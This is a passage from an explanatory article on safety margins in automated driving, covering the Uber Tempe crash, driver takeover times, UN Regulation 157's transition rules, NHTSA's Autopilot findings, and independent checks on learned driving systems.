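Volvo's simulation of its own factory AEB supports this. In 20 variations of the woman's movement, the system started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised the emergency. The car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the Volvo system's stated limit for pedestrians was 43 mph, about the speed of the car. But in a track test by Thatcham Research,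 a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard XC90 also either avoided a dummy or slowed considerably.

The factory system was off during the crash because it used the same radar frequencies as Uber's equipment, and the car's brake module had no rule for choosing between commands from the two systems. Uber had removed a working automatic backup and relied on a person instead.

The system did not alert the operator when the suppression began, and the alert sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for most of the last 6 seconds. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the pedestrian or reduce the force of the impact, but she would have had to act on what she saw, without help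 from the system.

Uber later removed the suppression, allowed hard braking for mitigation and let the braking build up four times as fast. It also moved its radars to another frequency so that Volvo's AEB could stay on. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. At that speed, a car braking at 7 m/s² can start as late as 0.8 seconds before the predicted collision and still stop in time, compared with 1.4 seconds at 45 mph. The lower speed gives the software more time to confirm a hazard, so the result is weak evidence that the delay had been unnecessary at the original speed.

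### How long a person takes to take over

Takeover time runs from the moment the car signals the driver to take over, or the hazard appears, until the driver first brakes, steers or otherwise takes control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

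Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device or doing a task that required looking away from the road. They were faster in urgent situations, after practice, and when the request came as a sound or vibration rather than only a visual signal. A later review, Weaver and DeLucia's *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (2022), also found that competing tasks made takeovers worse.

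An average response time is a poor basis for a safety margin, because many drivers are slower. Even the average of 2.7 seconds raises the safe distance in the RSS formula from 40 to 117 metres at 20 m/s. The driver's first input also only begins the correction. A driver who grabs the wheel after 2 seconds may need longer to understand the traffic and may steer the wrong way in the meantime.

Most of these experiments used driving simulators, where participants knew researchers were watching them and expected something to happen. An operator in the nineteenth minute of an uneventful drive, as in Tempe, may respond much more slowly. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what delays a driver's response than of the longest delay a designer has to allow for.

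### Ten seconds to hand back control

UN Regulation 157 sets rules for automated lane-keeping systems, which let the driver stop watching the road under certain conditions. When those conditions end, the system keeps driving and issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system may begin a minimum-risk manoeuvre, normally a controlled stop, no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand began, or earlier if there is a severe failure. Deceleration during the stop must normally not exceed 4 m/s².

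The ten-second transition period is well above the average takeover time, although some drivers in the experiments took longer. In ten seconds, a car travels 200 metres at 20 m/s and 361 metres at 130 km/h, the highest speed the amended regulation allows. Few sensors can reliably identify an obstacle at such distances. The transition period therefore suits events the system can foresee, such as the end of the motorway, but does not help when a pedestrian steps into the road.

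For sudden hazards, the regulation requires the machine to brake by itself. If another vehicle cuts in at a speed lower by v, the system must avoid a collision when the time to collision is greater than

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for long enough beforehand. The first part is the time needed to remove the difference in speed by braking at 6 m/s². The condition is therefore the time available from the stopping formula, with 0.35 seconds allowed for delay. For a difference of 20 m/s, it gives 2.0 seconds. A person with an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would not yet have touched the controls.

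Under the regulation, the machine backup handles the next few seconds, and the human backup takes over when there is time to prepare. If the person never responds, the machine must still bring the car to a stop.

### Drivers who were supposed to be watching

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver is always responsible. The system has no transition period because the driver is supposed to be supervising already. NHTSA investigated how this worked in practice after a series of crashes into stationary emergency vehicles.

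In June 2022, the agency reported on 16 such crashes. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. In the crashes with available video, the driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of 8 seconds before the impact. Forward collision warnings sounded in most of the crashes, and AEB intervened in about half.

A disengagement less than a second before impact leaves the driver almost no correction margin. At 20 m/s, with braking at 8 m/s², a driver who takes over one second from a stationary vehicle is already a quarter of a second too late to stop, even with an instant reaction. The 8 seconds of visibility would have been ample for a driver who was watching, so the failure came well before the disengagement, when the drivers stopped watching the road or assumed that the car would respond.

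NHTSA's final findings, published in April 2024, drew on a larger set of crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least 5 seconds before the crash, and in 19 of those for at least 10. Most drivers braked or steered too late, or not at all. The agency judged that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for what the system allowed drivers to do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen those checks, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

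Like the figures on terrain warnings in aircraft, these findings cover only cases that ended badly, so they don't measure how likely a driver is to fail. They do show that a driver may not respond even when the hazard has been in plain view for a long time.

Cameras that monitor attention can help, but they need a delay before they alert the operator. After the Tempe crash, Uber installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. An operator who looks down just as a hazard appears can miss it for those seconds and then still needs time to react. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 100 metres during a 3-second allowance and a 2-second response, before braking begins.

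### Checks on learned driving systems

Makers of learned driving systems have adopted several forms of independent check. Nvidia says that in the software it announced for the Mercedes-Benz CLA in January 2026, a learned network does the main driving while a conventionally built system runs in parallel and sets safety limits. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025), from the driverless taxi operator Waymo, describes an onboard validation layer that checks the paths a learned model generates.

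Both follow the general pattern of run time assurance, but neither account gives the figures needed to calculate a correction margin, such as the longest time from a hazard's appearance to full braking, the braking rate the check assumes, and how often it intervenes unnecessarily. Without these figures, an outsider can't tell whether a second stack intervenes at the last workable moment, well before it, or too late.

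A check can also miss errors that come from components it shares with the system it supervises. RSS works with any planning method, so it could supervise a neural network, but it needs the positions and speeds of other road users. In Tempe, the object data sent to Uber's planner mostly described a stationary object or a vehicle in the next lane, so an RSS check using the same data would not have triggered braking until the last moments. Volvo's AEB had its own sensors and pedestrian-recognition software, so it could have caught an error that a check on the planner alone would have missed.

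Two systems that can both command the brakes also need a rule for disagreements. When Uber and Volvo made their systems work together after the crash, they assigned priority according to the circumstances. A simpler rule is to always apply the harder braking command, but the car would make every false stop that either system commanded. If each system made one unnecessary stop in 10,000 kilometres, and never at the same time, the car would make two over that distance. Requiring both systems to agree would remove nearly all false stops but would let either system block a necessary one.

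Regulators could require makers to publish such details. When the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash, developers' safety self-assessments were voluntary under federal guidance, which included no way for developers to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The NTSB recommended making the assessments compulsory and having NHTSA evaluate them. The timing of Uber's action suppression is known in detail because investigators examined the system's data after the fatal crash.

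Developers of self-driving cars have most often cited the number of disengagements, occasions on which a safety driver had to take over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that a car tested on quiet roads can have very few disengagements and still be unsafe in heavy traffic. The count also leaves out timing, so a takeover with 3 seconds to spare counts the same as one with a tenth of a second to spare, although only the second nearly ended in a crash.
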